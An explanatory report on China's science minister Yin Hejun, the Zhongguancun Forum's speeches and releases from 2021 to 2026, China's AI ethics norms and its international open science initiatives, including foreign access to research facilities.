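# Yin Hejun, the Zhongguancun Forum and Chinese policy on AI and science

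## The Zhongguancun Forum and the minister of science and technology

The Zhongguancun Forum (ZGC Forum) is a science and technology conference in Beijing that dates from 2007. The city government now hosts it with several national academies and ministries, including the Ministry of Science and Technology, which Yin Hejun has led since October 2023. The forum matters for Chinese policy on AI and science because officials publish plans and standards there as well as making speeches.

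### The district and its forum

Zhongguancun is a technology hub in Haidian District, in north-west Beijing. CGTN (2023), the international arm of Chinese state television, noted that it is popularly called "China's Silicon Valley". Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), writing in the state news magazine *Outlook*, trace it to an "electronics street" of the early 1980s. It became the country's first national high-tech zone in 1988, its first national science park in 1999 and, in 2009, its first "national independent innovation demonstration zone", where the authorities try out reforms that may later spread to the rest of China. The name now covers a group of parks totalling 488 square kilometres. Companies there took in an estimated 8.6 trillion yuan in 2023, up from 3.6 trillion in 2014. By the spring of 2024, developers had registered and launched 107 large AI models nationwide, 47 of them from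 Zhongguancun.

The forum's first edition had the theme "Innovation, Cooperation and Development", and the organisers still describe its purpose in much the same terms. Beijing Municipal Government's *2025 ZGC Forum Annual Conference Opens in Beijing* (2025) lists its aims as sharing ideas across borders, discussing new technologies and future industries, and working on "global innovation rules and governance". The Beijing Municipal Government's general page, *About ZGC Forum*, also links Zhongguancun to national self-reliance in science and technology, and in the next sentence presents the forum as a platform for global exchange, so a speaker there can draw on either aim.

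The forum most likely skipped 2015, 2016 and 2022, although people usually call it annual. The city's list has a theme for every year from 2007 to 2026 except those three. In *ZGC Forum facilitates science, tech dialogue* (2022), China Daily announced an edition for late November 2022 under the theme "Open Cooperation for a Shared Future", but the city's list assigns that theme to 2023. Guo and colleagues counted 14 completed editions before the 2024 conference, which matches the number of themes listed for the years before 2024.

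Beijing Daily's *2024 ZGC Forum Annual Conference Plenary Session Takes Place* (2024) lists eight hosts for that year's forum: the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the commission that supervises the central government's companies, the national academies of sciences and of engineering, the China Association for Science and Technology, and the Beijing government. Yin's ministry comes first, but an announcement at the forum may come from any of the other hosts or from a guest.

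Each forum now lasts about five days. National leaders speak at the opening ceremony, followed by a plenary session where most speakers are invited scientists and business people. In 2024 they included Aaron Ciechanover, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and Lei Jun, the founder of the phone and car maker Xiaomi. Parallel sessions each cover one subject, such as AI. The organisers also run a technology trade fair, a start-up competition, a session for releasing results, and supporting events such as roadshows and cultural exchanges. The 2025 programme had 128 activities, up from 60 in 2021. *Science and Technology Review*'s *2021 Zhongguancun Forum Held in Beijing* (2021) reports nearly 3,000 projects on offer at the trade fair in 2021, but only 29 signed deals by the close.

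### The AI ethics norms of 2021

According to the city's description of the release session, "results" at the forum include science policies, research reports and indexes as well as inventions. One such release was the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee. The office responsible for carrying out China's national AI development plan had set up this expert committee to study the legal, ethical and social problems of AI. The committee had already issued eight broad principles, among them fairness, privacy, controllability and shared responsibility, in its *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, which Sun Yat-sen University reposted in 2024. The norms were meant to set out those principles in more detail.

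The Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence contain 25 articles. Six basic requirements apply to everyone: advance human welfare, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, take responsibility, and improve ethical literacy. Eighteen articles set more specific requirements for those who manage, develop, supply and use AI. Under the article on control, people must be free to accept or refuse an AI service, and to end an interaction or halt the system at any time. Suppliers must tell users that a product contains AI and label what it can and cannot do. Developers should make their systems more transparent and work towards systems that others can verify and audit.

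The committee's norms contain no enforcement procedure or penalties to back these duties, as the translators who put them into English at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out. The OECD's database of national AI policies classes the norms as non-binding and lists both the committee and the science ministry as the responsible organisations. The closing articles allow government departments, companies, universities and other bodies to draw up more specific norms to suit their needs.

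The ministry's notice, *"Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence" Released* (2021), dates the release to 25 September 2021 and does not mention the forum, but two other sources connect the norms to the forum. The forum held its plenary session that morning, and Beijing Municipal Government's *Five Major Innovation Achievements Released at 2021 ZGC Forum* (2021) includes "major industry norms" in its summary of what was released there. In an interview on a Tsinghua University page, Xue Lan, a senior professor at the university and dean of its Schwarzman College, explains why the norms were released at the forum.

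Xue says the venue was chosen for publicity. He calls the forum China's best-known gathering on technological innovation, with influence worldwide, and expected a release there to reach the most people. He also argues that norms are needed because new technologies run into problems, and if developers ignore the small ones, these can pile up until the whole of society turns against the technology and it cannot develop further. With clear norms, he says, companies know where they stand and government departments have something to work from. He compares innovation and governance to two wheels that have to turn together. He presents rules as a condition of growth, which suits an event that mainly promotes technology.

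### Yin Hejun

Yin was born in Shanxi province in 1963 and trained as an engineer. The South China Morning Post's *China names new science ministry chief to help lead hi-tech self-reliance drive* reports that he took a master's degree in radiophysics at Xidian University in 1989, worked for three years at Taiyuan University of Technology, and then wrote a doctorate on electromagnetic theory and microwave technology at the Institute of Electronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research organisation. The article gives 2005 as the date of the doctorate, which is almost certainly a slip for 1995, because China Vitae, a database of Chinese officials, lists him on the institute's research staff from 1995, and he was a vice-president of the academy by 2008. He became vice-minister of science and technology in 2015 and vice-mayor of Beijing in 2017. In Beijing he was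 also party secretary of the committee that manages Zhongguancun, so he knew the forum's home district well before he became one of the forum's hosts. He moved to neighbouring Tianjin as deputy party secretary in 2018 and returned to the academy in 2020 as vice-president and deputy party secretary. In October 2023 he took over the science ministry from Wang Zhigang, first as its Communist Party secretary and then as minister.

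China Daily's *Top legislature approves laws, decision* (2023), carried on the website of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, reports the vote of 24 October that removed Wang as minister and appointed Yin. The legislature's own notice, *Senior officials pledge allegiance to Constitution* (2023), reports that Yin took his oath the same day. He had become the ministry's party secretary a little over two weeks earlier. China Daily's *Yin Hejun appointed as minister of science and technology* dates that appointment to "earlier this month", citing the ministry's website. The South China Morning Post explained at the time that a ministry's party secretary has more authority than its minister and that by convention one person usually holds both posts, which makes it less odd that the party appointment came first.

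Yin still held both posts in late 2026. *Science Ministry's Leading Party Group Meets to Study the Fifth Plenary Session* (Liu, 2026) gives him both titles when describing a meeting he chaired on 30 October, and the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Leadership* page also lists both.

### What the ministry controls

Yin took over a smaller ministry than the one Wang had run for most of his term. In March 2023 the party leadership announced an overhaul that moved many of the ministry's offshoots and duties, such as those in rural and social development, to ministries with expertise in those fields. The science ministry kept overall design and coordination, along with the National Natural Science Foundation, a major funder of basic research. The overhaul also created a party commission for science and technology above the ministry. The following year, the South China Morning Post's *China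 reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology body* reported that Ding, a vice-premier and one of the party's top leaders, heads the commission.

In March 2024, Yin told reporters that the ministry's remaining job was strategy, reform, planning and services. The *Science and Technology Daily* report on his first appearance in the "ministers' corridor" (2024), a press slot at the legislature's annual session, also lists what he said the ministry should coordinate: strategic plans, policy measures, major projects, research forces, shared facilities and regional innovation. For AI, this mostly means research. Xinhua's *China outlines sci-tech priorities for 2026-2030 to underpin high-quality development* (2026) reports on a press conference where the ministry's programme included more research and development in AI itself and faster use of AI in the sciences.

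The lead on AI rules seems to have moved from the science ministry to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The science ministry backed the 2021 norms and was listed first among the ten bodies that issued the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)* (2023), general rules for research ethics that the party commission had approved. But the industry ministry is listed first on the draft rules for AI ethics review, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, ahead of the internet regulator. It also announced the final version, from ten departments, in April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Three months later, an international plan on AI ethics was released under the industry ministry's guidance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *China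 releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). The science ministry may well have contributed to these texts, but Yin's statements on AI carry more weight on research programmes, funding and scientific exchange than on what companies may do with their products.

### Two terms that recur

Scientific and technological self-reliance means not depending on other countries for critical technology. Legislators made it the "strategic support" of national development in the 2021 revision of the *Law on Science and Technology Progress*, which also has a chapter on international cooperation. One example of self-reliance is the 3A6000, a general-purpose processor that the Beijing company Loongson launched in November 2023. Its instruction set (the basic commands a processor understands) was designed in China, so Loongson needs no foreign licence to make the chip. Loongson's founder,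 Hu Weiwu, told Guo and colleagues that the world's computing depends on two Western-controlled platforms, one used in most PCs and the other in most phones, and that Loongson wants to build a third.

"New quality productive forces" is the leadership's term for economic growth driven by advanced technology and innovation. "Productive forces" is an old Marxist term for the labour, tools and knowledge a society uses to produce things. "New quality" refers to the hoped-for change from doing more of the same to doing something more advanced. Beijing officials apply the term to AI, quantum technology, robotics, drug development and commercial spaceflight.

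The two terms often appear together. Both are in the title of Part Three of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the national plan for 2026 to 2030, and Ding used both in a speech to the academies in July 2026. Any senior official who talks about science will use them, so Yin's use of them in a speech is little evidence of his own views. A departure from the formula, or an unusual emphasis on cooperation, would be more informative.

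### How official reports treat speeches

Most of what the public learns about a Chinese official's speech comes from an official report, a summary by a government office or state news agency. How much these reports cover tends to depend on the speaker's rank. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026), on Ding's July speech, is typical for a senior leader. It summarizes his points with the verbs "called for", "underscored" and "highlighted", and quotes no full sentence. Reports often leave out lower-ranking officials' speeches altogether. The account of the forum's 2021 opening in *Science and Technology Review*, drawn from Xinhua and the *People's Daily*, names only President Xi Jinping (who spoke by video), vice-premier Liu He and Beijing's party secretary Cai Qi.

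Beijing Daily named four officials who attended the 2024 plenary session and referred to the others only as "heads of relevant ministries", so its report does not show whether Yin Hejun was among them. The Yin it names is Yin Yong, the mayor of Beijing. An attendance list is good evidence that a minister came, but it does not show whether he spoke, because a report that summarises a vice-premier's speech may leave out a minister's remarks.

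Ministers are quoted when nobody in the room outranks them. Yin was the main speaker at the September 2026 press conference, and Xinhua attributed many points to him by name. In March 2024 the *Science and Technology Daily* went further and printed his own wording on how to develop young researchers, which was to start them earlier, give them more room, search for them more widely and follow them more closely. Press events are therefore a better source of his words than ceremonies.

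Party meetings fall somewhere in between. According to Liu, Yin chaired the session on 30 October 2026 and gave a speech, but Liu then attributes every point to "the meeting", using the phrases "the meeting held", "the meeting pointed out" and "the meeting demanded". Yin presumably said much of this himself, but readers can't tell which parts.

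## What official reports record from the forum, 2023 to 2026

The official English-language reports on the forum's last four editions do not quote Yin Hejun. They list him as a guest in 2025 and 2026, but he may still have spoken, because these reports sometimes list speakers only as guests. Beijing Daily's *Zhang Guoqing Attends and Opens the 2025 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2025) lists Heng Swee Keat, then Singapore's deputy prime minister, only as "present" at that year's opening. Heng gave a speech there, which Singapore's government published in full as *DPM Heng Swee Keat at the Opening Ceremony* (2025). The reports also do not name who chaired the opening ceremonies, a role that usually involves speaking briefly and could have gone to a minister.

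Chinese-language records may hold more, especially the ministry's Chinese website and the Chinese edition of its newspaper, *Science and Technology Daily*. The ministry's English website carries some accounts of Yin's meetings with foreign visitors, including one on 10 October 2023 with Jim McDonald, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering (China's Ministry of Science and Technology, 2023). But its list of English news items has no entries between 20 November 2023 and 21 November 2024, or between that date and June 2025, so it doesn't cover the 2024 and 2025 forums.

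### May 2023

The 2023 forum opened on 25 May under the theme "Open Cooperation for a Shared Future". Wang Zhigang was still science minister, and Yin was a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which was one of the forum's eight hosts. Yin does not appear in Xinhua's report, *2023 Zhongguancun Forum Opens in Beijing, Highlighting Int'l Cooperation, Openness* (2023), or in its captioned photographs of the ceremony, *2023 Zhongguancun Forum kicks off in Beijing* (2023).

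Yin Li, Beijing's party secretary, read out a letter from President Xi Jinping. (Yin Li, the mayor Yin Yong and Yin Hejun have different Chinese surnames that are spelled the same in English.) Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang then gave the main speech, in which he proposed improving the global governance of innovation, promoting international cooperation in science and technology, and doing more joint research on global problems. Xinhua's summary does not explain what better governance would involve.

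The only mention of AI in Xinhua's report is a remark by a foreign guest, Denis Simon, president of the Alliance of Global Talent Organizations. He said that China was on course to be among the world's leaders in fields from electric vehicles and batteries to AI and quantum computing. His forecast is about competition, not how China should govern AI.

Xinhua also quoted Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who looked forward to "in-depth exchanges" and closer international cooperation. The remark is bland, but it shows that Xinhua may quote a science ministry official, even one below the minister, in a report on an opening dominated by a vice-premier.

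### April 2024

Yin Hejun had been minister for six months when the next forum opened on 25 April 2024. Its theme was "Innovating for a Better World". Ding again gave the main speech, and Yin Li spoke for the city. Neither Beijing Daily's *2024 ZGC Forum Annual Conference Opens* (2024) nor the newspaper's account of that day's plenary session names Yin Hejun.

This time Ding mentioned AI. He first proposed an open "innovation ecosystem" in which countries would take part as equals and remove barriers to the movement of knowledge, technology and talent. His second proposal was to develop new quality productive forces together, and he offered wider cooperation in AI, life sciences, green energy and advanced manufacturing so that countries could share the results. His third was joint research on global challenges. His examples were climate change, environmental protection, energy security and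 food security, and did not include AI.

Ding did not say whose barriers he meant. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so his audience probably thought of those controls first. In the same speech he called self-reliance a strategic pillar of national development and promised to pool the country's resources to achieve technological breakthroughs. The two aims can fit together if China wants foreign partners but does not want to depend on them, though the summary does not indicate which would take priority if they conflicted.

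Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses innovation in development* (2024) kept the headings of Ding's three proposals but left out the list of fields, so anyone who read only Xinhua would not know that he had mentioned AI. Speakers in other years may also have mentioned AI in speeches whose summaries leave it out.

Chen Jiachang, another vice-minister, did most of the speaking for the ministry. According to Xinhua's *China to unveil major sci-tech achievements in upcoming Zhongguancun Forum* (2024), Chen told reporters eight days before the opening that the forum would concentrate on AI, life sciences and new materials. He also spoke on 29 April at a session on science diplomacy, the use of research ties in foreign relations. Science and Technology Daily's *Science Diplomacy* (2024) reports him as saying that China had helped to build a closer network of scientific cooperation since it published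 its International Science and Technology Cooperation Initiative in 2023. Beijing Daily lists the future of AI among the plenary session's topics and Piero Scaruffi, president of the Silicon Valley Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, among its speakers, but gives no details of what he or anyone else said about AI.

### March 2025

Yin first appears in the English reports in 2025. That year's forum ran from 27 to 31 March under the theme "New Quality Productive Forces and Global Science and Technology Cooperation", and Beijing Daily lists him among the guests at the opening ceremony. He also attended the plenary session later that day, according to the newspaper's *The Plenary Session of the 2025 ZGC Forum Annual Conference Convened* (2025). The report lists him with the officials who attended, separately from the seven scientists and business people who gave talks, so he probably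 did not give one.

Vice-premier Zhang Guoqing opened the forum in Ding's place. He asked participants to work together to guide the growth of new quality productive forces through innovation, tackle global challenges such as climate change and energy security, and spread the benefits of science to all countries. To spread those benefits, he suggested cooperation on research infrastructure, mutual learning and the sharing of results. Beijing Daily does not report any remarks by Zhang on AI. His point about shared benefits would cover AI along with every other technology, but the newspaper's summary mentions no funding, deadline or institution for it. A promise to share "innovation achievements" could mean anything from publishing papers to giving away valuable software.

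Heng, Singapore's deputy prime minister, was more specific. He asked how researchers could combine AI with precision medicine, which fits treatment to the individual patient, to develop new vaccines and therapies. He also asked how a better understanding of the brain could help students and workers prepare for AI and automation. Heng expected AI to fundamentally change the skills people need, and he wanted them to learn to use it to extend their abilities rather than fear that it would replace them. His government published the whole speech, so his views on AI at this forum are better documented than those of China's science minister.

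AI was a common topic outside the opening ceremony, and Lu and Yu (2025) called it "a crucial part of the forum" in *2025 ZGC Forum*, their report for *Science and Technology Daily*. Several parallel sessions covered embodied AI (AI that controls a robot or other physical machine) and artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Speakers at the plenary session included Wang He, founder of the robot maker Galbot, and Li Xiang, who runs the car company Li Auto. *Beijing Daily* lists humanoid robots and "intelligent connected vehicles" among the subjects.

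### March 2026

The 2026 forum ran from 25 to 29 March. Its theme was the integration of technological and industrial innovation, which means getting research out of laboratories and into production. Beijing Daily's *Ding Xuexiang and Yin Li Address the Opening Ceremony* (2026) lists Yin Hejun first among the other attendees.

A second account, *DDG Wang Binying at 2026 ZGC Forum* (2026), from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, names three people who addressed the ceremony: Ding, Yin Li and WIPO's deputy director general, Wang Binying. WIPO had less reason than a Beijing newspaper to arrange its account around the Chinese hierarchy, although it gave Wang plenty of space.

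Ding spent the first part of his speech on plans for three regional centres of science and technology, around Beijing, around Shanghai and in the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area. He then made three proposals to other countries. The first was to build a more open network of innovators, and the second was to cooperate more widely on basic research and the use of new technologies. The third was to make the governance of science and technology fairer and more inclusive by dealing properly with "regulatory conflicts, social risks, and ethical challenges".

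This third proposal is the closest any of the four vice-premiers' speeches comes to AI safety, judging by the English summaries. The summaries from 2023 to 2025 mention climate change and energy security as problems for science to solve, but not problems that new technology might itself cause. The 2026 summary includes such problems among the main points. "Regulatory conflicts" presumably refers to countries having clashing rules for the same technology, which already makes it harder for companies to sell AI abroad.

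There are reasons not to read too much into Ding's remarks. He was talking about science and technology in general, and Beijing Daily's summary does not mention AI, so his words would apply equally to gene editing. He also did not say which risks worried the government or who should deal with them. WIPO shortened the proposal to "more equitable and responsible governance of technology" and left out the three kinds of problem, so an earlier speech could have contained a similar list that no one translated into English.

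Wang is the only one of the three speakers whose reported remarks mention AI. She said that AI and other new technologies were crossing borders faster than ever and changing who gains from innovation. She presented intellectual property as the institutional basis for managing that change and pointed to two WIPO projects: a series of public discussions on new technologies and a new initiative, the Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange. Also at the opening, the Chinese Academy of Engineering released its yearly survey of the most active areas of engineering. Beijing Municipal Government's *Report highlights AI driving leap in global engineering fronts* (2026) says the academy identified 94 such areas in research and 95 in development, and stressed AI's role in advancing engineering.

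As in 2024, the ministry's reported speakers were vice-ministers. Lin Xin presented the programme to the press on 18 March, according to Xinhua (2026). Wang (2026) reports that Qiu Yong spoke at a session on ocean science about China's recent achievements at sea, including a new deep-ocean drilling ship and a crewed dive to 10,909 metres in the Mariana Trench. Since reporters covered a vice-minister's remarks, they would probably also have covered a full speech by the minister at a parallel session, but they could much more easily have missed a few words of welcome at the opening ceremony.

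### Whose position the speeches give

The vice-premiers' speeches set out the government's position. Ding and Zhang help lead the State Council, China's cabinet, to which Yin's ministry answers. Ding also heads the party commission above the ministry. When either of them makes an offer to other countries at the forum, Yin has to work within it, even if he would have put it differently. The ministry is a host of the forum and may well have helped draft the speeches, but we can't tell which parts it contributed, let alone which came from Yin.

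Ding had already offered cooperation in May 2023, five months before Yin became minister. Ding called for a global community of science and technology in 2024 and again in 2026, and in between Zhang made much the same offer of cooperation and shared results. Because the message changed so little from speaker to speaker, it is a poor guide to what any one of them believes. It is reasonable to conclude that Yin's ministry has instructions to pursue international cooperation, and in 2026 perhaps also to talk about risk and ethics. Yin's name in a guest list does not show how much weight he himself gives to those risks.

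### The ministry's AI session in 2026

The ministry also hosted a parallel session on AI, "Artificial Intelligence + Industry", on 27 March 2026. *Science and Technology Daily* and the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China organised it. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Facilitates Industrial Transformation* (2026) lists the session's subjects as large-scale commercial use of AI, new kinds of business built around AI, better use of data, and improved AI governance.

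Wu Jing, the newspaper's president, described the session as a practical step in the national strategy to speed up AI development. The keynote speaker was Yu Haibin, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who works on AI for industry. Yu expects AI to transform automated manufacturing from end to end. Today's automated lines mostly repeat fixed steps, but he said the new systems can perceive their surroundings, make decisions and act without human intervention, even in uncertain, changing conditions. He argued that combining them with large models and embodied AI would lead to "super-automated factories" that adapt to whatever goal their owners set.

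Two other speakers described similar changes in their own fields. Yin Dawei, a vice-president of Baidu's AI cloud business, said the industry's main trend was the move from large models to agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. (He, not the minister, is the "Yin" the newspaper quotes.) Liu Xin, who directs a planning institute under the Ministry of Transport, said that embodied AI was turning vehicles into autonomous agents, and that roads and waterways equipped with it could prevent trouble rather than react to it.

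The newspaper also launched an online platform at the session to match technology suppliers with users. Local governments, companies and industrial parks can offer settings for applying new tools, and technology companies and research institutes can offer the tools. The platform is meant to make matching cheaper and quicker, and it has a special service for AI in industry. The newspaper was reporting on its own product and gave no figures for users or completed matches.

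The newspaper reports no remarks on AI governance, the fourth subject. Someone may have discussed it, but the published account is about what AI can do for factories, transport and business. Yu's keynote would have been a natural place to start. The ethics norms released at the 2021 forum require that people be able to halt an AI system at any time, which is hard to apply to a factory that senses, decides and acts without human intervention. Someone has to notice a wrong decision before it reaches the production line and know which part of the system to stop. The newspaper does not say whether anyone raised this with Yu.

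The city's own AI programme on the same day emphasised open-source AI instead, which developers release for others to use and modify. Beijing Municipal Government's *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026) describes a main session on the subject and six parallel sessions. The organisers announced version 2.0 of FlagOS, an open-source project, and inaugurated the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Association and the Zhongguancun Artificial Intelligence Open Source Alliance.

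## The open science plans announced at the forum

At the opening ceremony in March 2026, the organisers announced that ten large Chinese research facilities would open to foreign scientists that year. The offer is part of China's policy on open science, the sharing of research results, data and facilities across institutions and borders. China set out the policy in three short documents, none of them a treaty, between November 2023 and December 2025. Only the latest mentions AI.

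### The 2023 initiative

China issued the *International Science and Technology Cooperation Initiative* (2023) alone. According to Xinhua's *China proposes int'l science and technology cooperation initiative* (2023), it did so on 6 November at a Belt and Road conference on scientific exchange in Chongqing. Yin Hejun had been minister for thirteen days. He presided over the conference, as WIPO's *Together for Innovation, Development for All* (2023) records, and Ding Xuexiang gave the opening speech.

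Most of the initiative sets out general principles. It calls for researchers and resources to move freely, for countries to work together on problems such as health and food security, and for everyone to respect research ethics and intellectual property. In it, China also opposes "bullying acts" in science and technology "under the pretext of national security". The text names no country, but American controls on AI chips were a year old by then.

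China made two promises of its own, a global research fund and more scientific aid to developing countries, but gave no sums or dates for either. Draft guidelines for joint research projects (2025), which Peking University posted, later proposed about 300 million yuan of state funding for about 55 projects in eight fields to carry out the initiative, or roughly 5.5 million yuan a project. This looks like ordinary funding for Chinese institutions and their partners, not the global fund.

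The initiative does not mention AI or data. Its closest reference is a call to develop and govern emerging technologies "in a more inclusive and prudent manner". China had published a separate initiative on AI governance the month before, which may explain the omission.

### The 2024 initiative and Chen Jiachang's case

The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Initiative on International Cooperation in Open Science* (2024) followed a year later as a joint text by the African Union, Brazil, China and South Africa. President Xi announced it at the G20 summit that November, and the full text came out on the 21st, according to Xinhua's *China launches international cooperation initiative in open science* (2024). Brazil hosted the G20 that year and South Africa the next, which probably helps explain the choice of partners.

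The four parties agreed that governments should invest more in open science, build major facilities jointly and open them to researchers, and transfer more technology to developing countries. Nearly every point is worded as a "should", with no amounts or deadlines. The parties again did not mention AI, data or models. They also left out the language about bullying and national security, but kept the call for a "non-discriminatory" environment. Perhaps China's partners did not want to sign a complaint aimed mainly at Washington, or perhaps China never asked them to.

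Vice-minister Chen Jiachang spoke at the 2025 forum on 28 March, in a session on how to carry out the joint initiative. Lu Zijian (2025), in *Open Scientific Infrastructure*, reports that Chen said it was necessary to open up and share research facilities, make good use of multilateral bodies and build better international platforms for sharing. Chen also called China "an active advocate and pioneer demonstrator of open science". Lu does not report Chen giving any reasons why sharing would benefit China or its partners.

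Some of the history supports him. The State Council told institutions in 2015 to open major facilities and large instruments to outside users, and Chen's ministry and two others issued detailed rules in 2017. Zhang Shiyun, who directs a research institute in Beijing, gave the session the example of Huairou Science City, a cluster of laboratories on the edge of the city. Ten of its 37 facilities were open, and they had supported 622 Chinese and foreign teams.

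### The action plan and its dates

The same four parties then wrote the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Action Plan for International Cooperation in Open Science* (2025). It lists 27 actions under six objectives: global governance, data sharing, shared facilities, scientific journals, public understanding, and help for developing countries.

Under the plan, the parties want to connect their data platforms, build shared services for researchers everywhere, and set up a lasting system to collect and preserve scientific data from around the world. They are more careful about biological and health data, which developing countries should share "wherever possible" and under suitable ethical rules. AI appears once, in an item on jointly developing computing facilities and "AI-enabled scientific applications". The plan does not commit anyone to share an AI model, its training data or its code.

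The plan is explicitly non-binding. Each party names a contact point, and the parties "may" take turns holding meetings. A country that wants to join must accept the whole text and get the consent of every existing party, so any of the four can keep it out. That rule is odd for a plan about openness, but exclusion does little harm because a country's scientists can apply to use a telescope even if their government hasn't joined.

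Sources give different dates for the plan's release. Liang, Sun and Hua (2026), in *2026 ZGC Forum Focuses on Global Innovation*, describe it as "released at the forum", which opened on 25 March 2026, and Cheng and Yang (2026), in *China promotes open science cooperation*, date the release to the opening day. But the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Press Room* lists the full text under 19 December 2025. Liu (2026), in *High-Level Meeting on International Cooperation in Open Science Held*, writes that Premier Li Qiang announced the plan even earlier, at the 2025 G20 summit.

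The earlier dates are right. Xinhua's *China to Open 10 Major Scientific Facilities to International Academia in 2026* (2026) describes the plan as a project that China and its partners began in 2025, and the opening of the ten facilities as a way to advance it. The offer of the ten facilities was new in March. Liang and colleagues write that the plan itself sets out how to share ten facilities, but the ministry's text gives no number and names no facility. It mentions only opening "multiple research infrastructures" to users worldwide. The reporters probably treated the two announcements as one, or the organisers presented the plan again with the new offer attached.

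### The ten facilities

Xinhua names three of the ten facilities. FAST, in Guizhou province, is a radio telescope with a dish 500 metres across. EAST, in Anhui, is an experimental fusion device that uses magnets to hold extremely hot gas in a ring-shaped chamber. The third, in Heilongjiang, reproduces the conditions of space on the ground so that researchers can test materials and equipment. Cheng and Yang add the Chinese Meridian Project, a network of ground stations that monitors the space around the Earth. Global Times' *Sharing extreme condition facilities with researchers from 11 countries* (2026) adds the Synergetic Extreme Condition User Facility (SECUF), a physics laboratory in Huairou.

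The other five facilities are unnamed. Cheng and Yang mention "particle observatories", which fits none of the five named facilities, so at least one of the unnamed ones is probably a cosmic-ray or neutrino detector.

None of the named facilities is for AI research, but Cheng and Yang present the announcement as part of an attempt to shape global norms on AI. They quote Yang Zhilin, founder of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on China's willingness to share large models openly. Companies such as Moonshot decide for themselves whether to release their models, and nothing in the action plan commits them to continue.

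At least some of the ten facilities were also already open to foreign researchers. FAST has taken applications from astronomers worldwide since March 2021, according to the China Association for Science and Technology's *In China, Seeing More Possibilities for Scientific Cooperation* (2026), and foreign researchers have worked at SECUF since its trial operation began in 2022. For these facilities the announcement mostly confirmed existing practice, which may still matter to foreign scientists who need to know that access will continue.

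### How a foreign scientist gets access

Physicists use SECUF to study materials under conditions that few laboratories can combine: temperatures close to absolute zero, very high pressure, strong magnetic fields and extremely short flashes of light. Cheng Jinguang, deputy director of the institute that runs it, told Global Times that the facility invites applications from anywhere in the world twice a year. A user committee reviews the proposals, and the researchers it selects use the equipment for free. A visiting team usually gets two or three weeks.

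With so little time, visitors depend heavily on the local staff. One Japanese graduate student arrived unsure whether the signals he had predicted would appear before he had to leave. The staff worked around the clock to keep the liquid helium flowing and tune the instruments, and he found the signals along with some features nobody had seen before. Days before a French team's experiment, a tiny crack let air into the cooling system and blocked it, and the staff and the French team repaired it together. The facility's own scientists told these stories to a state newspaper, so favorable accounts are to be expected.

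By April 2026, 16 institutions from 11 countries had run experiments at SECUF. It had provided 500,000 hours of user time. That total must combine the hours of many instruments running at once, because four years contain only about 35,000 hours. Foreign researchers used only 3 to 4 per cent of the time, or 15,000 to 20,000 hours. Cheng hopes their share will reach 20 per cent by 2030.

The Meridian Project shares data more than time on its instruments, which track how the Sun disturbs the upper atmosphere and the space above it. These disturbances can disrupt satellites and radio signals. Cheng and Yang report that the project has served 267 organisations in 18 countries, including Germany and Brazil. These figures are hard to interpret because an "organisation served" could be an observatory that uses the data every day or a university that downloaded one file, and the 18 countries may include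 China.

Foreign institutions can also become partners in the monitoring itself. The National Space Science Center's *Global Space Science Community Launches International Meridian Circle Program* (2025) reports that five, including South Korea's polar institute and Nigeria's space agency, signed agreements with the Chinese centre in June 2025. Such partners should have more say than users who wait for a committee's decision.

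Huairou has opened more of its facilities since Zhang described it. Huairou Science City's *Gathering Global Innovators* (2026) reports that 17 were open to the world by March 2026, up from ten a year earlier, and that they served more than 1,000 "innovation entities" in over 30 countries and regions. The total does not separate Chinese users from foreign ones, but if SECUF is typical, most of the use is Chinese.

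### What still stands in the way

Foreign researchers may find it easier to get time on a machine in China than to take the results home. Under China's Data Security Law of 2021 and the rules that followed it, an organisation must pass a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. This vaguely defined category covers data whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or public health. In 2024 the internet regulator exempted data generated through academic cooperation, provided that it includes no personal information or important data. Astronomers should therefore be able to export their measurements easily, while AI researchers who want Chinese patient records or genomes will find it much harder.

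The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars scientists from federal research funding if they take part in what it calls "malign foreign talent recruitment programs", including Chinese ones. In 2024 the European Union's member states agreed to recommend that universities check the security risks of their foreign partnerships. A cautious university may discourage its scientists from applying for telescope time, especially in fields with military uses, even though applying is very different from joining a recruitment programme.

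OpenAIRE, a European non-profit that builds systems for sharing research, took part in the same session as Chen in 2025 and published its impressions in *Bridging Continents Through Open Science*. It accepts that countries will keep control of their own data, but argues that this must not leave research isolated. It proposes common technical standards and legal arrangements so that national systems can connect without becoming identical. OpenAIRE also notes that the big commercial publishers have a strong presence in China, through regional offices and close ties with national institutions, and it wants public institutions and researchers to lead in setting the agenda. Its criticism is friendly, as it has worked with the Chinese academy's National Science Library since 2023, and it does not discuss any particular Chinese law.

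According to Gao Yali's report for *China Science Daily* (2026), Anna Lisa Ahlers of the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science said at a seminar in Paris in July 2026 that open science needs trust, governance and long-term commitment as well as equipment. A list of facilities or a non-binding plan gives a foreign laboratory little assurance about what the rules will be in five years.

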